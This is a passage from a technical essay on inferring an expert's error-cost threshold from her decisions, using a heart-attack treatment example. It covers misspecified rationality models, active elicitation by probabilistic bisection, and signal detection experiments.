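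The estimates err in these directions because most of her patients are below her threshold, so her slips produce more needless treatments than missed ones. If 80% of her patients were at 0.5 and 20% at 0.1, assuming β = 30 would give an estimate of 0.42 and assuming β = 3 would give 0.08. If the two groups were the same size, the slips would balance and any assumed β would give 0.3.

The first row of the table matters because β = 1 is a common default. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which implicitly sets it to 1. For this doctor, that would give a false negative a negative cost, as if she preferred missing a heart attack to treating one.

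More records would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. With 10,000 decisions and an assumed β of 3, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 0.51 to 0.54. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't decide the way the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

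Estimating β together with c removes the error here. The log-odds of treatment are −2 at q = 0.1 and +2 at q = 0.5, so the line through them has a slope of β = 10 and crosses zero at c = 0.3. This requires at least two levels of risk. If every patient had the same q, the observer could learn only the product β(q − c), and any value of β would fit the records when paired with some value of c. The observer could also detect a wrong assumption about β by comparing the predicted and actual treatment rates within each group. With β = 3, the fitted model predicts that she treats 48% of high-risk patients, but she treats 88%.

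### Why some theorems call a wrong β harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, which seems to contradict the table. Their observer, however, infers a reward function, which scores the possible actions and outcomes, and the scores can be of any size. To give the doctor's observer the same freedom, let H be the cost of a false positive and B the cost of a false negative, without requiring that they add up to 1. The log-odds of treatment are then

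β[qB − (1 − q)H].

An observer who assumes β = 30 when the true value is 10 infers costs a third of their true size, H = 0.1 and B = 0.233. A false negative is still 2.3 times as bad as a false positive, and dividing H by the sum of the two costs gives c = 0.3. The observer can safely fix β or the sum of the costs, but not both.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point with an explicit condition. Assuming the wrong noise level is equivalent to rescaling the rewards, provided that the observer allows the rescaled rewards. This condition is not met when the two costs must add up to 1.

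The freedom to rescale is also why researchers who study human feedback often can't estimate β. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), β isn't identifiable unless people also respond to a calibration task whose rewards the observer knows. In inverse decision theory, β is identifiable from ordinary decisions because the observer has already fixed the scale of the costs by convention.

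Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a low β when there is no good estimate of it. In their simulated navigation tasks, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. The table shows the reverse, with a larger error for an assumed β of 3 than for 30. But their observer saw only five pieces of feedback and averaged over many possible rewards. A low β sensibly keeps the observer close to its initial beliefs when there is so little evidence. Given thousands of decisions, a low β no longer has this effect and instead makes the observer explain consistent behaviour by extreme values.

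They also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β. That doesn't hold when an observer fits a single c to many different cases. Suppose a flawless doctor with c = 0.3 sees the caseload in the example, and so treats every patient at 0.5 and none at 0.1. An observer who assumes β = 3 estimates her c at 0.66, which would mean she considers a false positive twice as bad as a false negative.

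The shape of the noise matters less than its size, as long as the observer sees patients on both sides of the crossover. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer who assumed the wrong noise distribution recovered the wrong values from a learner's choices. But for the doctor with patients at 0.1 and 0.5, a curve based on normally distributed errors gives the same c = 0.3 as the Boltzmann curve, because both curves are symmetric. If the doctor saw only patients at 0.05 and 0.10, the observer would have to extrapolate to the crossover, and the normal curve would put it at 0.33.

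### How much worse the decisions become

Suppose a hospital uses an estimate c′ as its threshold when the right threshold is c. It decides wrongly only about patients whose q lies between the two. Each of them adds |c − q| to the expected loss, so the excess loss per patient is

∫ |c − q| f(q) dq, taken over q between c and c′,

where f(q) is the density of patients at each level of risk. If the density is roughly constant over this range, the excess loss is about

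½ f × (c′ − c)².

The harm grows with the square of the error in c because doubling the error doubles both the number of patients the hospital misjudges and the average harm from misjudging each one.

If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at a new hospital, then f = 1, and with c = 0.3 the lowest possible expected loss is c(1 − c)/2 = 0.105 per patient. The estimate of 0.18, from assuming β = 30, adds 0.0075, or about 7%. The estimate of 0.52, from assuming β = 3, adds 0.025, or about 24%. The second estimate's error in c is less than twice as large as the first's, but it adds more than three times as much loss. An error of 0.01 in c would add only 0.05%.

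For comparison, if the doctor decided about these patients herself with β = 10, her random errors would add about 14%. A hospital that applied the estimate of 0.18 without random errors would therefore make better decisions than she would, even though the estimate misrepresents her values. With the estimate of 0.52, the hospital would do better to let her decide.

The density can change the result completely. In her original caseload, nobody has a risk between 0.18 and 0.3, so the estimate of 0.18 leads to the right decision for every patient. The estimate of 0.52 leaves every patient with a risk of 0.5 untreated and raises the expected loss by 47%.

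Because small errors in the estimate add so little expected loss, a hospital could make good decisions with an estimate that describes the doctor badly. Suppose her true c is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.04. If risks are evenly spread, using the estimate raises the expected loss by only 2%. But the doctor considers a false negative 49 times as bad as a false positive, and the observer reports 24 times. The estimate would mislead an observer checking whether she follows a guideline on acceptable risks.

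A single threshold also limits the damage in unfamiliar populations, because in a one-off decision no patient can add more than |c′ − c| to the expected loss. For the estimate of 0.52, the worst population consists of patients with risks just below 0.52. The hospital would wrongly leave them all untreated, at an added loss of about 0.22 each. By contrast, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, warn that when a machine optimizes an inferred reward over many steps, some new environments will greatly amplify a small error in that reward.

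### An expert who is only known to be nearly optimal

An observer who distrusts every detailed model of the expert might assume only, for example, that the doctor's expected loss is within some small amount Δ of the minimum. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this assumption can leave c unidentifiable, however small Δ is.

Their proof generalises the earlier example of two doctors who have different costs but follow the same rule. The doctors have c = 0.5 − ε and c = 0.5 + ε, and both treat every patient whose probability of illness is at least 0.5 − ε. The density of patients is Δ between probabilities 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε, and all other patients are certain to be ill or certain to be well. By the excess-loss formula, the second doctor's loss is 2Δε² higher under the shared rule than under her own best rule, and this difference is far less than Δ. Because the doctors follow the same rule, any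 estimation method will be wrong about c by at least ε for one of them at least half the time. With Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the doctors have c = 0.3 and c = 0.7, only 0.8% of patients are uncertain cases, and the second doctor's excess loss is 0.0008.

The lemma is somewhat less discouraging than it sounds, because its proof relies on a caseload chosen to suit Δ. For a caseload with a given density f, the excess-loss formula implies that a doctor who switches to treatment at t has a c within about √(2Δ/f) of t. Suppose risks are evenly spread, she treats patients whose risk is 0.3 or higher, and the observer knows that her loss is within 0.005 (roughly 5%) of the minimum. Then c lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so she considers a false negative between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a false positive.

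Observing more decisions would not narrow this range. To narrow it to between 0.29 and 0.31, the observer would have to know that the doctor was within 0.00005 of the minimum, a hundred times closer. Few people could show that without already knowing the doctor's c.

### Allowing for an error in each decision

Researchers in inverse optimization infer what someone is optimizing from the solutions the person chooses. They often apply the tolerance to each decision instead of to the average. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, count a choice as acceptable if its cost is within δ of the best available. The doctor may then treat a patient whose q is up to δ below c, or not treat a patient whose q is up to δ above c.

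The tolerance widens the bracket around c by δ on each side. In the first bracketing example, six decisions put an optimal doctor's c between 0.08 and 0.13. With δ = 0.05, the limits become 0.03 and 0.18, so a false negative could be from 4.6 to 32 times as bad as a false positive.

If the observer doesn't know δ, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating it along with the objective, by finding the smallest δ that makes every decision acceptable. This works badly for a doctor who slips. Suppose she also absent-mindedly discharges a patient at 0.60. The smallest δ that makes all seven decisions acceptable is then 0.235, which puts c at 0.365, halfway between the discharged patient at 0.60 and the treated patient at 0.13. This one slip reduces the apparent cost of a false negative to 1.7 times that of a false positive, because the estimate depends entirely on the two decisions that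 are hardest to reconcile.

Minimising the average shortfall, another of their methods, doesn't recover her c either. Raising c a little reduces the apparent shortfall for each untreated patient above c and increases it for each treated patient below c, so the total is smallest when the two groups are the same size. This amounts to rate-matching again and gives the same range, 0.13 to 0.40.

The weakness matters less for these methods because they have a different purpose. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues want to predict a person's next choices, including imperfect ones. They point out that the observer can't learn the true objective from her choices, because many objectives have the same best solutions. A manager forecasting demand for hospital beds could accept that limitation, but an observer who wants to learn the doctor's c could not.

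### What carries over from reward inference

Some general theorems show that a false model of a person can do much more harm than the wrong β does in the example. Most of that additional harm depends on features that a single threshold lacks.

Hong and colleagues prove that for any problem with a continuous range of actions, and any set of recorded actions, there is a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof makes this person unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, within bands so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. A yes-or-no decision has no such bands, so if a doctor treats 80% of patients at some level of risk when the model predicts 12%, the observer can see that her behaviour differs greatly from the model.

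Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when the observed behaviour is slightly off. For example, two people who barely care about the outcome but have opposite preferences behave almost identically, yet the measure used in the theorem treats their rewards as far apart because it ignores the size of rewards.

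If each doctor's two error costs add up to 1, two doctors can't both be nearly indifferent in this way. When β is 10 and patients' risks vary widely, doctors with c = 0.3 and c = 0.5 treat noticeably different numbers of patients. The problem returns when the noise is large relative to the costs. With β = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a doctor with c = 0.2 treats 51% of patients and one with c = 0.8 treats 49%.

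Their other results need similar translation:

- A slightly wrong discount rate, meaning the rate at which people devalue later rewards, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. A single treatment decision has no later steps to discount.
- A slightly wrong model of what actions lead to can do equal damage. The nearest equivalent here is a wrong q. Since one value of c has to fit all the patients, a small error in q shifts it only a little.
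- The model of a perfectly optimal person tolerates no misspecification at all, because two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank the other policies differently. A value of c ranks every decision rule. If a doctor with c = 0.3 uses a threshold of 0.32 by mistake, the estimate is off by only 0.02.

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring theorem. If the probabilities of the person's choices vary smoothly enough with the reward, both in reality and in the model, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the distance between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues hardly examine whether this condition is realistic. They also object to the measure of error and to the assumption that the data determine a unique reward.

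For a Boltzmann-rational doctor, the condition holds and c is a single number, so these objections are much weaker. But the bound is useless in the worked example. Far from the crossover, a change in c barely affects her choices, so the constant in the theorem is very large. For an assumed β of 3, the bound on the squared error is about 23, although the squared error can't exceed 1 and is actually 0.05.

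The experiments are more informative than the general theorems because they are closer to the problem of finding c: in each, the observer had to infer a single number. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, in three small grid worlds where the unknown was the value of reaching a goal. The error in the inferred value grew steadily, without sudden jumps, as the person departed further from the model.

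They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The observer's estimate improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards their actual behaviour.

A model that is wrong about the type of mistake can still do a lot of harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated people with several kinds of irrationality. The observer's accuracy varied fairly little between kinds when it knew which one applied, but it lost far more accuracy than that when it assumed every person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. For example, a simulated person who looked only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away, and the observer concluded that she didn't want the better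 one.

This agrees with the example of the doctor who ignored one of two signs, where the estimate of c stayed wrong however many decisions the observer collected. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards and learning from it how to infer rewards, instead of assuming a model of the expert. Ghosal and colleagues used a more limited version of this to estimate β from five responses to each of four known rewards. This improved the results even for people with systematic biases. Both methods work only if people behave the same way when pursuing their own goals as they do in the tasks with known rewards.

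### Options that the expert didn't have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the expert could choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper bag infers that she likes bright packaging and high prices.

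Simulations varied which routes through a grid a person could demonstrate and which ones the robot believed she could. Some of the robot's mistakes were harmless on average. The expected harm is provably zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and the reverse mistake, with the two sets swapped, is equally likely. By far the worst results came when the person's options left out the best route and the robot's set only partly overlapped hers. The average loss in those cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included all of hers. In the worst cases, she chose the poorest of the routes the robot thought were available to her, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

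To reduce this risk, Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should err towards assuming too many options. If the person had at least two options and the robot's set contains them all, the set must contain something worse than her choice. This protection fails for yes-or-no decisions, because an expert who loses one option has only one left. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.1 sends home a patient at q = 0.6 because the hospital has no free bed. An observer who assumes that she could have admitted him infers that her c is above 0.6.

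If beds run out for a fifth of her patients, regardless of their risk, she still admits 80% of those above her threshold. An observer who picks the threshold that conflicts with the fewest decisions still gets 0.1. If beds run out for three fifths of her patients, she sends home most patients at every level of risk, and the same method puts her threshold above the risk of every patient she saw. With a record of when the hospital was full, the observer could leave out the decisions made at those times.

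## Does it help to choose which cases the expert sees?

An observer who reads old files can't choose the cases, and can learn little about c from most of them. If the doctor is willing to help, the observer can look for cases close to her threshold and ask her to decide them. Robertson and colleagues call their version of this approach "cooperative inverse decision theory". A machine picks a case, the expert classifies it, and the machine uses her answer to pick the next one. They treat this as a game in which only the expert knows at the start which threshold she considers right, and both players want the machine's final estimate to be as close to it as possible.

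If the expert never errs, the machine can keep halving the range that contains her threshold, c. It first shows her a patient at q = 0.5. If she treats him, her threshold is no higher than 0.5, and the machine tries 0.25 next. After four answers, the midpoint of the remaining range is within 0.032 of c, and after six it is within 0.008. An observer who sees evenly spread cases in the order they arrive would need about 74 decisions to be 95% sure of getting within 0.05, and about 370 to get within 0.01. Robertson and colleagues prove that if the machine starts with no information about where the threshold is, no other way of choosing cases gives a smaller expected error.

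It also no longer matters how rare borderline patients are, provided that the machine can find or invent one at whatever risk it needs.

### Probabilistic bisection

Simple halving can't recover from a mistake. If a doctor with c = 0.3 discharges the first patient by mistake, the machine permanently rules out everything below 0.5. Robertson and colleagues therefore use probabilistic bisection, a method from the 1960s that makes part of the range less probable without ruling it out. The method requires a number α, between a half and 1, which is the assumed probability that any one answer points towards the threshold.

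1. Spread the belief about the threshold evenly from 0 to 1.
2. Find the median of the belief, and show the expert a patient at that risk.
3. If she treats the patient, her threshold is probably lower, so multiply the belief below the median by 2α and the belief above it by 2(1 − α). If she doesn't, do the reverse.
4. Go back to step 2.

Half of the belief is on each side of the median, so the total stays at 1. If she flips a quarter of her decisions at random, α should be 0.75, and the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.5.

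The doctor with c = 0.3 treats the first patient, at 0.5. This leaves 75% of the belief below 0.5, with a density of 1.5, and 25% above it. The new median is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. She also treats the second patient, at 0.33, which raises the density below that point to 2.25 and moves the median to 0.5/2.25, or 0.22. She doesn't treat the third patient, at 0.22, so the machine cuts the belief below 0.22 to 25% and raises the density just above it to 3.375. The median is now 0.22 + 0.25/3.375, or about 0.30.

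In the fourth round, she slips.

| Round | Risk of the patient | Her decision | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Treat | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Treat | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | Don't treat | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.296 | Treat (a slip) | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Don't treat | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.28 | Don't treat | 0.31 |

The slip moves the estimate away from 0.3, and two correct answers bring it back.

In the long run, the error shrinks geometrically, meaning by a roughly constant factor per answer. Each correct answer multiplies the belief at the true threshold by 2α, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 2(1 − α). If a share α of her answers are correct, the logarithm of that belief grows on average by

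α ln(2α) + (1 − α) ln(2(1 − α)),

which is positive whenever α is above a half. With α = 0.75, the belief at the true threshold grows by about 14% per answer, and after 50 answers it is typically about 700 times its starting height. Since the total is always 1, a belief that high can cover only a very narrow range. With α = 0.51, the growth is only 0.02% per answer, so the method depends on her accuracy staying well above a half.

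The machine must also avoid overestimating her accuracy. If it assumes α = 0.95 when she is right 75% of the time, the average growth is negative, because the loss from each mistake is larger than the gain from three correct answers.

### Answers close to the threshold

A Boltzmann-rational doctor is less accurate near the threshold, unlike an expert who flips a fixed share of her decisions. With c = 0.3 and β = 20, the doctor decides correctly 98% of the time at q = 0.5, but only 55% at 0.31 and 50.5% at 0.301. As the machine's estimate of the threshold improves, the cases that could refine it further lie closer to the threshold, so the machine learns less from each answer.

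Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, solve this by repeating each question. In the doctor's case, the machine would show her several patients at about the same risk and count each decision as a vote. After m votes, it stops if one side leads by at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)).

The winning side is then wrong with probability at most γ/2, no matter how close the patients are to the threshold. The machine treats the result as a single reliable answer and updates its belief with an α slightly below 1 − γ/2.

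With γ = 0.1, even a unanimous vote takes ten patients. The Boltzmann-rational doctor would have to decide roughly 18 cases at a risk of 0.4 and roughly 2,000 at 0.31. Frazier and colleagues prove that the error still shrinks geometrically with the number of votes. But it shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the total number of decisions, and this is no better than the rate for an observer who runs a regression on old files.

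Gretta and Price (2023) study the same problem with a list of n risk levels in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. The number of decisions needed to find a level at which the doctor's treatment rate is within ε of 50% grows in proportion to log n / ε². Adding levels requires few extra decisions, but halving ε requires four times as many, and no method can avoid this. For the doctor with β = 20, a treatment rate within 5 percentage points of 50% corresponds to a risk within 0.01 of c.

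The exponential advantage that Robertson and colleagues report for their method therefore applies to experts whose accuracy doesn't fall near the threshold. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the long-run advantage is a constant factor. A decision at the crossover carries β²/4 units of information about c, which is 100 for β = 20, whereas a decision from an evenly spread caseload carries about 20 on average. Ideally chosen cases would reduce the 1,900 decisions needed for a precision of 0.01 to about 380. That would still spare a busy doctor many decisions, and the reduction would be larger in a hospital where borderline patients are rare. Robertson and colleagues also point out that the error shrinks geometrically until the estimate is within any fixed distance of the threshold, so most of the benefit remains when only a rough value is needed.

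### An expert with a random threshold

The voting procedure doesn't require a model of why the expert is inconsistent. Robertson and colleagues justify this with the lemma mentioned earlier, which shows that a random threshold can represent any expert who acts more often as the true risk rises.

To see why, let Z(q) be the share of patients at risk q whom she treats, and suppose Z rises from 0 to 1. Before each patient, we draw a number u at random between 0 and 1 and set the threshold at the lowest risk at which Z reaches u. A patient's risk q is at or above this threshold exactly when Z(q) ≥ u, which happens with probability Z(q). So the random threshold reproduces her treatment rate at every risk. No other distribution of thresholds does so, because Z(q) must equal the probability that the threshold is at or below q.

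For the doctor with c = 0.3 who flips a quarter of her decisions, the threshold is 0 a quarter of the time (she treats anyone), 0.3 half of the time, and too high for any patient to reach a quarter of the time (she treats nobody). The median is 0.3, so the machine finds c. The mean would be 0.4, counting an unreachable threshold as 1. The Boltzmann-rational doctor's thresholds follow a bell-shaped curve centered on 0.3, with half of them between about 0.245 and 0.355.

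The lemma also covers groups. Suppose each patient goes at random to one of three doctors, whose risk thresholds for treatment are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The group treats a third of patients with risks between 0.1 and 0.2, two thirds between 0.2 and 0.6, and everyone above 0.6, so the median threshold is 0.2. The three would also adopt this threshold by majority vote. The most reluctant doctor can't raise the estimate by refusing to treat anybody, because the median would still be 0.2. The machine can also search for other points of the distribution, such as the risk at which the group treats a quarter of patients, to measure how far the doctors disagree. But it can't distinguish three consistent doctors from one erratic doctor with the same treatment rates, so it can't tell whether the spread reflects values or errors.

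Robertson and colleagues expect experts with missing information to treat more often when the true risk is higher, but they don't prove it, and the doctor who read only one of two signs was an exception.

### Finding the wrong threshold faster

Even when the lemma applies, it guarantees only that some random threshold fits the expert's decisions, and the median of that threshold need not equal her c. The doctor who ignored base rates had c = 0.5 but consistently treated everyone whose true risk was at least 0.1. The machine needs only six answers to place her threshold within 0.008 of 0.1. With repeated votes, it would also arrive at 0.1 for the doctor with c = 0.25 who could see only one of the two parts of each patient's risk. The observer still needs the right expert model to correct either estimate.

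Choosing the cases can also change how the expert decides. Selecting patients by their risk doesn't alter anyone's risk, so an optimal expert would keep the same threshold. But an expert who doesn't take in all the evidence relies partly on what cases are usually like, and the machine's selection changes that. The rationally inattentive doctor with c = 0.3 had a crossover of 0.52 because she treated only a tenth of her patients. If the machine gave her a varied set of cases in which she treated half, and she adapted to it, her crossover would be 0.3, equal to c, and the bias would be gone. If she kept expecting patients like those in her clinic, her crossover would still be 0.52.

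Experiments on rare targets suggest that she might not adapt. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies of visual search in which making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. People usually make this shift when they are told after each case whether they were right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical professionals and novices tried to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% during each block of trials. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

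The order of the blocks mattered too. Novices who had the feedback block first stayed just as reluctant afterwards, even though half of the cells were abnormal again and nobody was correcting them. A machine that learns a doctor's threshold doesn't tell her whether she was right, so she may well keep deciding as she does in her clinic. The estimate would then be a fair guide to how she decides at work, but it would include any bias from her usual caseload.

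### Tests on simulated experts

Robertson and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of simulated expert, each of which classified 30 cases from a pool of 10,000. The first flipped a quarter of her decisions at random. The second was a group, simulated by drawing a new threshold for every case from a bell-shaped distribution. The third misjudged the risks because her weights for two features were random numbers between 0.8 and 1.2 times the correct weights, which were equal. In all three tests, the estimates approached the target faster with chosen cases than with unselected ones.

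Only the third expert makes systematic errors, and they are mild. A doctor who ignored one of the two features, giving it a weight of zero, would make a more severe error. The third expert's weights were as likely to be too high as too low, whereas the primary care practitioners described earlier gave probability estimates that were far too high for nearly every patient.

The test on the breast tumour data also compared estimates after 15 and 30 cases. The table gives the average error in the threshold for experts who used 15, 25 or all 30 of the measurements.

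| Cases shown | 15 measurements | 25 measurements | All 30 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, as they came | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| 15, chosen | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| 30, as they came | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| 30, chosen | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.047 |

Choosing the cases reduces the error by roughly two thirds or more, measured against the threshold that the ordinary method found on the whole training set. Doubling the number of cases hardly helped the ordinary method, which is odd because Laidlaw and Russell's bound for an optimal expert implies that the error should roughly halve. This is probably because few of the tumours were borderline, so most of the extra cases were obvious. If so, the threshold found on the whole training set may also be imprecise.

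Robertson and colleagues list the lack of human subjects as their main limitation. Human answers could cause problems that their simulations leave out. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten sessions on different days. Some of the choices were repeated, and for certain pairs participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. They were less consistent about pairs they found difficult. A machine that searches for a threshold asks mainly difficult questions, so the answers it gets should be less consistent than answers to a random sample of cases.

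Many participants also changed how much weight they gave to the patients' features between sessions. Keswani and colleagues simulated such changes and compared adaptive questions with random ones. With five features per case, the better of two adaptive methods usually recovered and then did better than random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, the adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen questions to suit preferences the person no longer had. The adaptive methods also lost their advantage when the model left out much of what the person cared about. Searching for a single threshold is simpler, so these problems should affect it less. Discarding a doctor's first few answers as practice would still be sensible.

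### Deciding cases and describing trade-offs

An observer could ask the doctor directly how she weighs the two errors, without showing her any cases. Robertson and colleagues object that people find it harder to reason about their preferences in the abstract than to classify examples, and they call this the description–experience gap.

Psychologists use the term for something more specific. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read a description of these options take the certain loss, as if they gave the rare loss too much weight, while most people who learn about them by pressing buttons and seeing what happens take the gamble, as if they gave it too little. The average gap is 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and 7 when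 both are risky. This research compares two ways of learning the probabilities of outcomes. It finds distortions in both directions, and it doesn't show that decisions about cases reveal people's values better than statements do.

Robertson and colleagues also use the term in a third sense, for the difference between how an expert would normally classify cases and how she classifies them to teach the machine. Suppose a doctor's crossover is 0.1 but she considers 0.25 the right threshold. To teach the machine 0.25, she has to change her answers for patients between 0.1 and 0.25. The share of such patients, which is 15% in an evenly spread caseload, measures this difference. But if her crossover is too low because she can't see part of the evidence, she can't tell which patients these are, since if she could, she would not have been misclassifying them.

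People can describe their trade-offs fairly consistently with some help. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) showed ten people pairs of imaginary cancer tests. For each test, a chart gave the number of correct and incorrect diagnoses among 100 patients, and the person chose the test they would prefer their doctor to use. A program halved the range of possible thresholds five times, using the answers to four comparisons each time. For six of the ten people, c was 0.125 or 0.141, so they considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. The other estimates ranged from 0.031 (31 times as bad) to 0.359 (1.8 times as bad).

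Each person then made 15 more comparisons, and the estimates predicted 91% of these choices on average. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The six agree so closely partly because the method's halving can end only at multiples of 1/64. The estimate of 31 times is very imprecise, since the final range for those two people runs from 20 to 63. The 15 extra comparisons used the same charts, so they can't show whether these people would make the same trade-off when deciding about a patient.

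The number of questions rises quickly if the observer wants to learn about more than the two errors. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds other attributes, such as costs, to the comparisons. Its method needed 120 questions to recover the weights with two attributes and 200 with three. The paper tested the method on known weights instead of people.

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing how people describe error costs with how they decide cases. The participants were postgraduate students with healthcare experience, most of them doctors. They listed and discussed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act in groups, and then each participant divided 100 points among those harms. The share of points given to needless action is c. Some groups also decided whether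 to act in written cases, and the researchers took the action threshold to be the probability at which half of the answers favoured action.

| Decision | c from weighing the harms | Threshold from deciding cases |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Isolate for possible COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Participants seemed to treat a failure to isolate as 1.3 times as bad as needless isolation when they weighed the harms of COVID-19 isolation, but 3.1 times as bad when they decided cases. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle "first do no harm" may have had more influence in the group discussions. They also noticed that participants argued about how severe a harm was while neglecting how rarely it would happen, so the points are not a reliable measure of c either.

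Biased judgements of probability could also explain the difference. In the tuberculosis cases, a panel of four experts supplied the probabilities, and the participants saw only descriptions of patients. If the participants judged the odds of drug resistance to be 1.9 times as high as the panel did, a c of 0.51 would produce a threshold of 0.36. For COVID-19, the factor would have to be 2.4. Both factors are modest compared with those for American practitioners, who overestimated the odds of pneumonia at least fivefold. Asking the participants for their own probability in each case would have tested this explanation.

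Researchers are already applying thresholds of this kind to AI systems. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* reports a 2026 test of a diagnostic model at several cut-offs. One was 42.3%, the probability at which half of primary care clinicians would treat, which is the median of the group's random threshold. If those clinicians overestimated the risk of infection, their c is higher than 0.423, and applying this cut-off to a model with accurate probabilities would lead to treating patients whom the clinicians would not want to treat.

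## Do people who are told the costs set the right threshold?

An observer who estimates a doctor's c can't check the estimate, because nobody knows her true error costs. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the costs by telling people what each correct answer is worth and paying them accordingly. They can then see whether people's decisions match the payments.

### Signal detection theory

In most of these experiments, people judge something they can barely see. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such tasks, assumes that each case gives the person a noisy impression, x. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 when action is called for and on −d′/2 when it isn't. The distance between the two centres, d′, is the person's sensitivity. If d′ = 1 and both kinds of case are equally common, nobody can be right more than 69% of the time. The person acts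 when x reaches a criterion, k. A criterion of zero is neutral, because an impression of zero favours neither answer.

An impression x is e^(d′x) times as likely when action is called for as when it isn't. An optimal expert acts when the odds that action is called for reach c/(1 − c). If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule puts her criterion where this likelihood ratio equals

LR* = [(1 − π)/π] × [c/(1 − c)],

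so k* = ln(LR*)/d′.

The observer never sees x, but can infer d′ and k from how often the person acts. Let H be the share of cases requiring action in which she acts, and F the share of the other cases in which she acts. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and k = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients are having a heart attack, and she treats 84% of those who are and 50% of those who aren't. Then z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is 0, which gives d′ = 1, k = −0.5 and a likelihood ratio of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, at her criterion. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives odds of about 0.067, or a threshold of 6.3%, so she seems to consider a false negative about 15 times as bad as a false positive. By assuming the two bell curves, the observer can infer this from knowing which patients were ill, without knowing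 the probability for each one.

### What the observer would infer

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) recruited 319 people online. In each trial, two squares appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and participants said which had more. In some trials, a correct "left" earned three points and a correct "right" earned one, or the reverse. Wrong answers earned nothing, and the points counted towards a cash bonus. Participants saw the payoffs either before or after the dots. They received no feedback.

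Suppose a correct "left" earns three points and a correct "right" earns one. A participant who wrongly says "right" misses out on three points, and one who wrongly says "left" misses out on one, so the assigned cost ratio is 3. With equal base rates, an observer infers a cost ratio equal to the likelihood ratio at the participant's criterion, which is 3 raised to the power of (observed criterion ÷ optimal criterion).

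| Three points for | Payoffs shown | Median distance of criterion from neutral | Optimal distance | Inferred cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Before the dots | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Right | Before the dots | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Left | After the dots | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
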